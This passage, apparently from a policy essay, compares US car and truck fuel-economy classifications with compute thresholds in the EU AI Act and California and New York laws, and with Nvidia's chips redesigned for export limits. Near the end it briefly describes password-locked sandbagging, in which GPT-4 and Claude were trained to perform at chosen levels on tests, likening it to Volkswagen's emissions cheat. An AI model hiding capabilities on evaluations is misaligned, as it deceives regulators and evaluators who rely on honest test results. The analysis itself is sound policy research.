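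The rules account for only a little of this extra weight. All-wheel drive adds about 150 pounds to a crossover, which by Anderson and Auffhammer's estimate raises the risk to people in the other vehicle by 6 or 7 percent. That increase matters across millions of vehicles, but it is far smaller than the difference in risk between a sedan and a full-size pickup, and full-size pickups were trucks before the rules existed.

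Jacobsen came closest to isolating the deaths that the rules caused. In *Fuel Economy and Safety* (2013), he estimated the risk in collisions between each pair of vehicle types, adjusting for some types attracting more dangerous drivers. When he simulated stricter standards, each additional mile per gallon led to 149 more deaths a year if cars and trucks had separate standards, but close to no change if a single standard covered both.

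The difference arises because separate standards push car buyers into smaller cars without reducing the number of trucks that might hit them. A single standard also moves some people out of trucks, which makes everyone else safer. The estimate covers changes in which vehicles people buy under the flat standards that footprint targets later replaced, so it does not apply directly to the crossovers of the 2020s. But it compares two designs of the rule, so it does not attribute every death involving an SUV to the rules.

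The evidence on pedestrians concerns SUVs in general. Justin Tyndall, in *Pedestrian deaths and large vehicles* (2021), compared American cities where SUVs had spread quickly with those where they had spread slowly. He estimated that about 1,100 fewer pedestrians would have died between 2000 and 2019 if the additional SUVs had been cars. He found no sign that the larger vehicles made motorists safer overall.

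Drivers killed roughly 100,000 pedestrians in the United States over those two decades, so SUV growth accounts for about 1 percent of the deaths and can explain only a small part of their sharp rise after 2009. If the rules caused a quarter of the growth in SUVs, they would account for around 275 deaths. That estimate may be too high, because the vehicles the rules added were mostly crossovers, which have lower fronts than large SUVs.

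The shape of a vehicle's front affects how likely a pedestrian is to die when hit. In a 2023 study of almost 18,000 pedestrian crashes, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that vehicles with hoods more than 40 inches high were about 45 percent more likely to kill the pedestrian than those with a sloping front and a hood of 30 inches or less. Tyndall (2024) estimated that an extra 10 centimetres of front-end height raises the risk of death by 22 percent.

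Higher ground clearance helps a vehicle qualify as a truck, and raising the body usually raises the hood, although hood height has never been part of the definition. Subaru raised the 2005 Outback by about 2.8 centimetres. Tyndall's estimate implies that this would make a collision about 6 percent more likely to kill the pedestrian, but the estimate is an average over many kinds of vehicle and may not hold for a low wagon. Pickups have the tallest fronts, but their hoods have risen mostly for style and to make room for cooling equipment, neither of which affects their legal category.

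The new definition could change the front of some vehicles more than the old one did, because from model year 2030 a crossover that qualifies by the off-highway route will usually need a bumper edge about twice as high. If a penalty returns and some companies redesign their crossovers to qualify again, those vehicles may be more dangerous to pedestrians than the ones NHTSA has just reclassified.

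## 2022 to 2026: thresholds in AI law, and chips designed to meet them

Legislators who want to place extra duties on the most capable AI models face much the same problem as NHTSA did in 1977, when it had to decide what a vehicle was chiefly for. Capability is hard to define in a statute and hard to measure, so most of them have used a proxy, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. Nobody has yet shown that a developer built a model to stay below such a threshold, but there is very good evidence that a company has designed chips to meet legal limits. In October 2022 the United States set numerical limits on the chips that companies could sell to China, and about a month later Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced a version of one of its chips that met them.

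### What a compute threshold measures

Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would then correspond to the car's speed.

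For an ordinary language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text that the model trains on. Training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A developer can also calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieve. Suppose a company has 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second, and runs them at 40 percent of that peak. The company reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten days and 10²⁶ in a little over three months.

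Legislators like compute thresholds partly because developers can work out whether a law will apply before they spend the money on training. They have to reserve chips and gather data first, so they know early how much compute a training run will use. Outsiders can check that figure afterwards against the chip-hours that cloud companies already record for billing. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies without a separate exemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million.

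All of this helps only if compute is related to capability. Researchers have found that as compute rises, a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly and its performance on particular tasks improves, though less predictably. Tests of capability would track the danger more closely, but a developer can run them only after training, and there is no standard method. Two evaluators might disagree about whether the same model crosses a threshold, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test. The article therefore treats compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, take the same view and add that every threshold is somewhat arbitrary, like a speed limit of 65 miles per hour instead of 66.

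NHTSA's 20 centimetres of clearance is the same height as it was in 1977, but 10²⁵ FLOP can train a more capable model every year. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP could match one that would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP three years earlier. Improvements after the main training run can have the same effect as another five to thirty times the compute. Some small models are also dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, it found tens of thousands in under six hours. Weil and colleagues expect any fixed threshold to become obsolete, and think updating is perhaps the most important element of an AI policy.

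### The European Union's presumption

The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and in California's SB 53, the first of the state laws, differ in level and in who can change them.

| Law | Line | Duties above the line | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | The Commission, by revising its guidelines |
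| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ FLOP | Model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | The Commission, by delegated act |
| California SB 53, all frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations | A short report on each new model, incident reports | The Legislature |
| California SB 53, large frontier developers | $500 million in annual revenue as well | A published risk framework, summaries of risk assessments | The Legislature |

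The upper European tier, for models with "systemic risk", legally depends on capability. The official text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, covers models with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This cumulative count includes fine-tuning (further training for particular uses) and the generation of synthetic training data.

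Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Developers do not have to count compute for safety tests, failed experiments or, in distillation, the training of the "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate. The European Commission also accepts estimates within a margin of 30 percent, so a provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used slightly more than 10²⁵.

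A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, it can argue in the same notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, and the upper-tier duties apply while it waits for an answer. It can use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It can't argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because under the guidelines safeguards count as part of compliance.

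The Commission judges "most advanced" relative to the models that exist at the time. As the leading models improve, it should therefore become easier for a provider to argue that a model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't belong in the category. This partly corrects for the threshold becoming outdated, but only for providers that make the argument.

The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to the European Commission, the criteria include capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools. The provider can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. NHTSA had no comparable power to declare that a crossover that met the truck criteria was a car. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without new legislation, but the figure was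 still in the consolidated text of July 2026. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

Companies often train another developer's model further, and the AI Act does not specify when such a company becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission sets the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. It chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. If a company exceeds the threshold when modifying an upper-tier model, the modified model is also in the upper tier, and the company takes on the upper-tier duties.

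If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it before it counts as the provider. That is twice the amount that would put a new model in the upper tier. If the original developer keeps the training figure secret and the company cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the 10²⁵ threshold. The company's limit is then about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the limit it would have if it knew the figure.

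When a developer trains its own model further, however, the guidelines treat everything it does after the first large training run as part of the same model, so it can't restart the count by renaming a fine-tuned version. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

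### Compute and revenue in the American states

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order set up reporting duties for models trained with more than that many operations, or more than 10²³ if the training used mainly biological sequence data, and it let the Secretary of Commerce change both numbers. At the time, 10²⁶ was roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4. That was only about a year's growth, because the compute used for leading models was increasing four- or fivefold a year. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in 2025.

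California used the same figure in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes fine-tuning and other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier model. The definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation, which the European guidelines cover at length.

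Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates count, a big company can't avoid the threshold by moving its training to a subsidiary with no revenue.

Most of the demanding duties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. It must also send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford this, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train the most capable model in the world without having to publish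 a framework. The Legislature seems to have been aware of this problem, since its findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that it may then need to pass more legislation.

Only the Legislature can change California's thresholds. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider how early a developer can tell that the law applies to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

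The version of New York's RAISE Act that lawmakers passed in 2025 used a different test, covering models that both exceeded 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

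The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, adopt California's definition of a covered model. They also adopt its $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, but the definitions are in the statute. Illinois's SB 315 also uses compute and revenue thresholds.

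American vehicle law developed separate definitions of a truck for fuel economy, tariffs, emissions, taxes and safety. California and New York, by contrast, now share one definition of a frontier model. This is simpler for developers, but a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations falls outside both laws. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is in the upper tier in Europe but outside the frontier category in both states.

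### Levels that companies set for themselves

AI companies also set their own thresholds, which are not legal categories. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has two levels, High and Critical, for dangerous capabilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A model reaches High if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for High models, and also during development for Critical ones.

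These levels depend on capability instead of compute, and the company decides when a model has reached one. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without firm evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. A company can make such a judgement quickly. It can also loosen or tighten the levels by rewriting its framework, without any vote.

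SB 53 connects the two systems. It requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their capability thresholds, but lets them choose those thresholds. California could therefore take action against a company that ignored its own framework, but would find it much harder to act against one that set its thresholds too high.

### Nvidia's chips for China

The US export rules of October 2022 came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. A company needed a licence to sell a chip to China if the chip met both of two conditions. One was a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated as

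processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The other threshold was a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992 (312 × 16), and its link speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by lowering either number. In November 2022 it announced the A800, which kept the A100's processing performance but had a link speed of 400. Nvidia told Reuters that the chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The H800, which followed in 2023, was a version of the newer H100 with the link speed cut from 900 to 400. Its processing performance was more than three times the limit.

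When thousands of chips train one model, slower links make them spend more time waiting for data from each other, though engineers can work around much of the delay. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024. The model uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the formula above its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the European threshold.

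In October 2023 the Bureau dropped link speed from the test, kept processing performance, and added performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau added density to stop companies from replacing one large chip with several small ones. For most data-centre chips, the restrictions began at a processing performance of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density was 3.2 or more. The new thresholds covered the A800 and the H800, and Nvidia prepared three replacements.

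| Chip | What the rule limited | Limit | Chip's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Link speed | 600 | 400 |
| H800 (2023) | Link speed | 600 | 400 |
| H20 (after October 2023) | Processing performance | 2,400 | 2,368 |
| L20 (after October 2023) | Performance density | 3.2 | 3.14 |
| L2 (after October 2023) | Processing performance | 1,600 | 1,544 |

The H20 was 1.3 percent below its limit. Its link speed went back up to 900 gigabytes per second, since the rule no longer limited it, and its memory was faster than the H100's, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35. Memory speed often determines how fast a chip can run a finished model, so the H20 was competitive with the H100 for running models, though much weaker for training them.

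Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around an export threshold, she would control that chip "the very next day". But Nvidia's H20 stayed on sale for more than a year. In April 2025, under the next administration, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. By August the government had agreed to issue licences in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

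The limits then rose sharply. In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200, whose processing performance is almost seven times the H20's, in return for 25 percent of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule put this into effect by letting the Bureau consider licences case by case for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits, at about 15,800 and 4.8 terabytes per second.

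### Why the chips are clearer evidence than any AI model

Nvidia designed the A800 to qualify under a rule that counted the speed of the link between chips. Its link is slower than that of the A100, which Nvidia sold before the limit existed. This change is easier to interpret than all-wheel drive in a crossover, because no customer wants a slower link. When the government changed what it counted, Nvidia changed its designs to match and restored the link speed it had cut.

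No similar case is known for AI models. Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, and an outside estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would hide a gap as small as the H20's. Regulators mostly learn about models above the threshold. Providers send the Commission a compute figure to two significant digits, but only for models that have crossed it or will. A developer that stops at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't have to send a notice. Even if the figure leaked, the developer could plausibly explain that a smaller training run costs less.

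The chip rules also put far more money at stake. Without a licence, Nvidia could not sell a restricted chip in China, and in 2023 China and the other restricted countries accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of its data-centre revenue. The AI laws let developers sell models above the thresholds and mainly require testing, documentation and reporting. Developers may have had too little reason to design around the thresholds so far, or a few may have done so without outsiders being able to tell.

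## What the vehicle case predicts for AI categories

Published comparisons between vehicle classes and AI thresholds are brief. The closest is in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), which catalogues ways companies could obey the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. Its historical examples include a 2001 Chrysler that counted as a light truck, presumably the PT Cruiser. The paper appears to get the details wrong. It attributes the classification to the distance between the vehicle's wheels, but Chrysler qualified the PT Cruiser as a truck through its removable seats and cargo space. It also says Chrysler imported vehicles as cars and then tore out the seats, which sounds more like what Ford did with its Transit Connect vans. The paper acknowledges that little avoidance of the AI Act has been documented so far.

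Nobody seems to have used the fuel economy record to predict when an AI category will fail, so the predictions below are inferences from the vehicle history.

### When a category redirects products

The truck category had the most effect on what companies built and sold when four conditions held together. The difference in regulatory burden between cars and trucks was large, changing the attribute that decided a vehicle's category cost manufacturers little compared with that difference, buyers wanted the vehicles in the less strictly regulated category, and regulators were slow to revise the definition.

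Classifying a vehicle as a truck was worth at most $90 to a carmaker in 1979 and about $3,100 in 2022. The equivalent in AI law is the cost of the extra evaluations, documents and security measures required for a model above a legal threshold. A carmaker saves money on every vehicle it moves to the less strictly regulated category, but a developer pays for most of these duties once per model, however many people use it. Avoidance should therefore be more common among developers that earn little from each model than among the largest ones. This prediction would be wrong if large developers designed models to stay below a threshold that carried only light duties. They could well do so, because companies may fear a regulator more than the penalty, as when Japanese carmakers added weight to their cars to meet standards backed by a fine of only about $10,000.

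The second condition follows from the theory in Ito and Sallee's working paper. A target that varies with weight acts like a subsidy for weight, and it causes more waste when makers can change weight more readily. Carmakers could cheaply add removable seats or an inch of clearance, but average footprints grew by only 5.4 percent in sixteen years. Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo, who wrote the part on definitions in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, consider training compute hard to circumvent because it still contributes a great deal to what a model can do.

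Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, are less confident. They estimate that building on an existing model can take as little as a tenth of the compute needed to train one from scratch. They also estimate that a developer can replace about 99 percent of the training compute by letting the finished model use 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer. This is expensive for a popular model, because the developer trains it once but needs the extra compute for every answer. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a widely used model's answers can together take several orders of magnitude more compute than its training.

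The vehicle case predicts that developers near a compute threshold will move compute into whatever the law does not count, such as, in Europe, the training of a distilled model's parent. The prediction would be wrong if models just below a threshold divided their compute between development stages in the same way as models far from it.

Buyers wanted SUVs for reasons unrelated to fuel economy law. The nearest AI counterpart to the crossover is the small, cheap model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3-mini, which matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that OpenAI's mini models crossed 10²⁶ operations. Customers like small models because they are fast and cost less, so these models should take a growing share of use, and some people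 will wrongly attribute the growth to the thresholds. This prediction fails if customers keep choosing the largest models for most work. Researchers could test whether a threshold contributed by comparing developers that sell in Europe with those that do not, much as SUV sales abroad help in judging the effect of the American rules. Buyers' tastes matter less when a product above the threshold cannot be sold at all. For example, Chinese companies bought Nvidia's chips with slower links because they could not get the faster ones.

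American export limits on supercomputers are a closer precedent than cars for the slow revision of AI thresholds. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article on legal rules that rely on proxies, gives the history. In 1991 the limit was 195 million theoretical operations a second. The government raised it to 1,500 million in 1994 and 7,000 million in 1996, and four more increases took it to 85,000 million by the end of 2000. By then, the measure no longer tracked the danger, because buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Raising the limit did not fix this, yet the government kept the same measure until 2006.

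Over the decades, more vehicles moved into the less strict category, whereas a fixed compute threshold puts more AI models into the stricter one each year. About 20 models appeared to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, as Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. This growth will probably create pressure to raise the thresholds, but the longer a threshold stays in place, the more companies will have planned around it and want to keep it. Quick revisions to the thresholds with little dispute would be evidence against this prediction.

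### A model just below 10²⁵ FLOP

A developer that would otherwise train a model with slightly more than 10²⁵ FLOP could stop just short of that threshold to avoid the upper-tier European duties. It would have to weigh the burden of those duties against the drawbacks of a weaker model.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act costs as much as €400,000 (about $450,000) for some systems and models and adds up to 17 percent to development costs. Neither figure is specific to the upper tier. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* puts the cost of a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations at over $100 million in 2024. If cost is proportional to compute, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $10 million.

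The value of a stronger model has to be assumed. Say that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to what the model earns, and that without the law the developer would keep training until another dollar of compute brought in only a dollar. If *C* is the compute it would choose and *T* is the threshold, stopping at *T* costs it

price of compute × (*C* × ln(*C* ÷ *T*) − (*C* − *T*))

The first term is the value it gives up and the second is the training it no longer pays for.

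| Compute the developer would choose | Value lost by stopping at 10²⁵ | Training cost saved | Net cost of staying below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $1.05 million | $1 million | $0.05 million |
| 1.3 × 10²⁵ | $3.4 million | $3 million | $0.4 million |
| 2 × 10²⁵ | $13.9 million | $10 million | $3.9 million |
| 10²⁶ | $230 million | $90 million | $140 million |

A developer loses very little by giving up the last tenth of its planned compute, because that tenth was barely worth buying, but the loss grows quickly with larger cuts. If compliance costs $450,000, only developers that would otherwise have chosen between 1 and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP gain by stopping below the 10²⁵ threshold. If compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of training, the range extends to about 1.9 × 10²⁵. A company planning a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would lose $140 million by stopping below the threshold to avoid duties that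 cost a small fraction of that.

On these assumptions, the European threshold should redirect a few smaller developers and none of the leading ones. The effect on any one developer would also be brief. A developer whose training runs grew four- or fivefold a year, as those of leading models have, would pass through the narrower range in about two months, and most developers would skip it between one model and the next.

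Avoidance on this scale would also be hard to detect. The Commission accepts errors of up to 30 percent in a developer's estimate, which is about as wide as the range in which stopping short of the threshold is worthwhile. Developers do not have to report models below the threshold, but the Commission receives figures for those above it and could check whether suspiciously few fall between 1 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. If the gap reached well beyond 2 × 10²⁵, or a leading developer stayed just under the threshold for several generations of models, it would mean that companies will do much more to avoid the duties than the calculation suggests.

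### Less compute without a law

Even a clear fall in a developer's training compute would not show that the developer was avoiding a law. Developers want to reduce compute anyway because it costs money, as *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch's main explanation was that OpenAI could gain more by extending the later stages of training on a smaller model than by making the first stage bigger.

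The law is an unlikely explanation. President Trump had revoked the federal order with the 10²⁶ figure in January 2025, and California did not adopt that figure until September, the month after OpenAI released GPT-5. Europe's lower threshold was in effect when GPT-5 came out, but GPT-4 had used about twice that much compute more than two years earlier. OpenAI would have had to train GPT-5 with less than about half of GPT-4's compute to stay under it.

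Someone who knew the compute totals but not the dates of the laws could easily have taken the drop for avoidance. Better evidence of avoidance would be a total just below a legal limit, with no cost or performance reason to stop there, like the bunching of Japanese cars at the weight boundaries.

### A modification kept under a third

Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The limit rises with the original's compute, as in an attribute-based standard. Suppose a company plans to spend 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a modification. If the original took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 4 × 10²⁴ and the upper-tier duties apply. Starting from a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ raises the limit to 10²⁵, so the company avoids those duties and will usually also get a more capable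 model. Footprint targets similarly gave carmakers a reason to make vehicles larger.

Few modifications come near the limit today, but more may soon. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that post-training, the training stages after the first large run, takes 10 to 20 percent of a leading model's training compute, and many observers expect the share to rise. A company that did a similar amount of post-training on someone else's model would use between a tenth and a quarter of the original compute.

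Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a lower limit for the 2023 US executive order, which would have counted fine-tuning once it exceeded 15 percent of the original model's compute. They chose that figure because they found a statistically significant improvement in performance, of about 2 percent, when fine-tuning reached 14.4 percent. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used an absolute limit of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and a cost of more than $10 million. An absolute limit doesn't rise with the original model's compute, so it gives a company no reason to prefer a larger original model.

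A company could also steer a model with prompts instead of retraining it. Yew and colleagues suggest that some will do this so that they can deny having substantially modified the model. They are discussing the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, but prompts use almost no training compute, so the method would work here too.

If the rule influences companies' choices, modifications should start to cluster just below the one-third threshold once budgets are large enough to reach it, and companies with large budgets should favour larger original models. If companies turn out to choose original models only on price, quality and licence terms, the prediction is wrong.

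### A developer near $500 million in revenue

Ito and Sallee summarize three studies of company size thresholds in other fields, and the results are mixed. One found that livestock farms shrank to stay under the size limit for milder federal rules. Another found that companies moved to counties with looser pollution rules but did not seem to change their size, although the Clean Air Act exempts small firms. The third found suggestive evidence that companies shrank to avoid the Sarbanes-Oxley securities rules.

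An AI developer has much less reason to stay small than a farm does. Suppose a company has revenue of $490 million and expects to double it next year. To stay at $500 million, it would have to turn away $480 million in sales to avoid publishing and following a risk framework. Even if that work cost several million dollars, the company would clearly do better to grow.

Delaying revenue is much cheaper. California's threshold is based on gross revenue in the previous calendar year, so a company heading for $505 million could stay under $500 million by starting a few large contracts in January instead of December, which would put off the extra duties for a year. This resembles relabelling, since the company and its models stay the same. The vehicle case predicts occasional delays of this kind at most. That prediction would be wrong if a frontier developer kept its revenue just under $500 million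 for several years while demand for its models was growing.

### Four results out of five

The truck definition accepted any vehicle that met four of five clearance minimums, and nearly all the crossovers that met exactly four missed the one for approach angle. The AI laws of Europe, California and New York do not count test results in this way, but a future capability threshold might. If a law covered any model that reached a set level on at least four of five tests, a developer could avoid it by falling short on two, and would pick the two that its customers care about least. A company that earns its money from programmers would keep its model good at coding and might let it fall short in virology and chemistry.

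The public could gain from this, because a developer that really removes its model's knowledge of virology has made the model safer, whatever its motive. By contrast, a crossover with a low bumper does not save enough fuel to make up for the easier standard. But a developer might hide an ability instead of removing it. Yew and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 and Claude to perform at chosen levels on a test when the prompt contained a password, and compare it with the software that Volkswagen used to lower emissions during tests. Many tests are available, so a company could also choose those on which its model looks weak, which would be harder to call cheating.

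Raising a car's body met three of the five clearance minimums at once, so the overlap between them made avoiding the car standard easier. AI abilities also overlap, but this makes avoidance harder. A developer that makes its model do badly on a test of cyberattacks may also damage the coding ability it sells, so it would look for abilities to weaken that are separate from the rest of the product.

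If this prediction is right, models that narrowly escape the rule will tend to fail the same two tests. The prediction is wrong if they fail different tests, or if models already failed those two before the law existed. A regulator would need to record results before adopting the rule, because a weakness shared by most models can have ordinary causes, just as engineers had several good reasons to build a low bumper.

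### Where the comparison is weak

Complying with current AI laws costs little compared with training a model. The $450,000 estimate is less than half a percent of a $100 million training run, while the $3,100 that truck status was worth in 2022 is about 9 percent of the price of a $35,000 crossover. The incentive to stay out of a regulated category could grow if legislators went further. Developers could lose months of sales if a law made them wait for approval before release, and Nvidia changed its designs within weeks when the export rules stopped sales altogether.

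AI developers also sell capability, which training compute helps to produce. A carmaker could get a car classified as a truck by adding features buyers liked, such as height and all-wheel drive. A developer that cuts compute to stay below a threshold usually makes its product worse, unless it has found a more efficient method. In that case, it would want to use the method on a larger model too.

The European Commission can also designate models below 10²⁵ FLOP, so a developer that builds a very capable model just under the line cannot count on avoiding classification, although the Commission has to notice the model before it can designate it. A developer slightly above the line may find it cheaper to contest the classification than to redesign the model. Avoidance is more certain to succeed in California and New York, which wrote their thresholds into the definition itself.

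There are also far fewer AI developers than car models. Ito and Sallee could count vehicles at each weight, but a researcher studying AI may have only a dozen relevant models a year, many with uncertain compute figures. Even if the predictions are right, there may never be enough data to confirm them statistically. Internal documents or accounts from former employees would be better evidence.

### Remedies and what they cost

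*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested, observes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp boundaries. If duties increased gradually with compute, developers would have no single point worth designing around. Arnold and Bernardo recommend tiers, in which a smaller developer might have to report on its models but not evaluate them. But duties would still jump at each border between tiers. For example, EPA's emission rules for 2027, since abolished, would have let Ford's Super Duty pickups emit more than three times as much carbon dioxide as its F-150, according to The New Republic's *The Truck-Size Loophole in the EPA’s Car Emissions Rule*.

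Requirements that rise smoothly with compute would remove the notches, but the footprint curve showed that a slope spreads the incentive over every product and makes the response harder to detect. They would also make every developer's exact compute total matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether compute counts twice when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, and whether it counts at all when an experimental technique brings no improvement. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for settling such questions. A developer can't sensibly do a fraction of a risk assessment, so a few tiers with small steps between them are probably the most that is practical.

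Using several criteria helps only if the law combines them in the right way. SB 1047 tried two ways. In May 2024 the bill covered a model if it took more than 10²⁶ operations *or* could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size. The final bill dropped the second test and required more than 10²⁶ operations *and* a training cost above $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the first version was meant to keep covering capable models as training became more efficient, and the second to avoid covering cheap ones as compute prices fell. A developer can escape an "and" rule by staying below either limit, but has to stay below both to escape an "or" rule. Nvidia escaped an "and" rule for chips by lowering only the link speed.

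A capability criterion creates uncertainty, and companies that can't tell whether a law covers them may do too much or too little to comply. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a compromise in which regulators test every model above a compute threshold and restrict only those with dangerous results. This limits the harm from setting the threshold too low but misses dangerous models below it. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that anyone yet knows which properties to test for, and point out that dangerous properties are likely to arise during training, when they are hardest to assess.

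Scheduled revision addresses the fourth condition. Arnold and Bernardo name three objections: companies can't plan, agencies may extend a law far beyond its purpose, and states may lack the expertise. They suggest fixed review dates, a clause stating the law's purpose and limiting future changes, and a competent agency with enough staff. *The governance misspecification problem* supports similar measures but notes that agencies often treat periodic reviews as a formality and that little evidence exists on whether purpose clauses work.

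Carmakers raised the first objection in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Comments on NHTSA SAFE III NPRM* (2026), which called additional lead time for classification changes "an acute need". NHTSA gave the companies until 2030. AI developers replace their models much faster and should need less notice, though a company that had already reserved chips for a large training run could fairly complain if the threshold changed halfway through. Maldonado goes further and wants a federal centre to maintain a definition that follows the most capable models. This would stop the category from growing to hundreds of models, but a developer might not know before training whether its model would be included.

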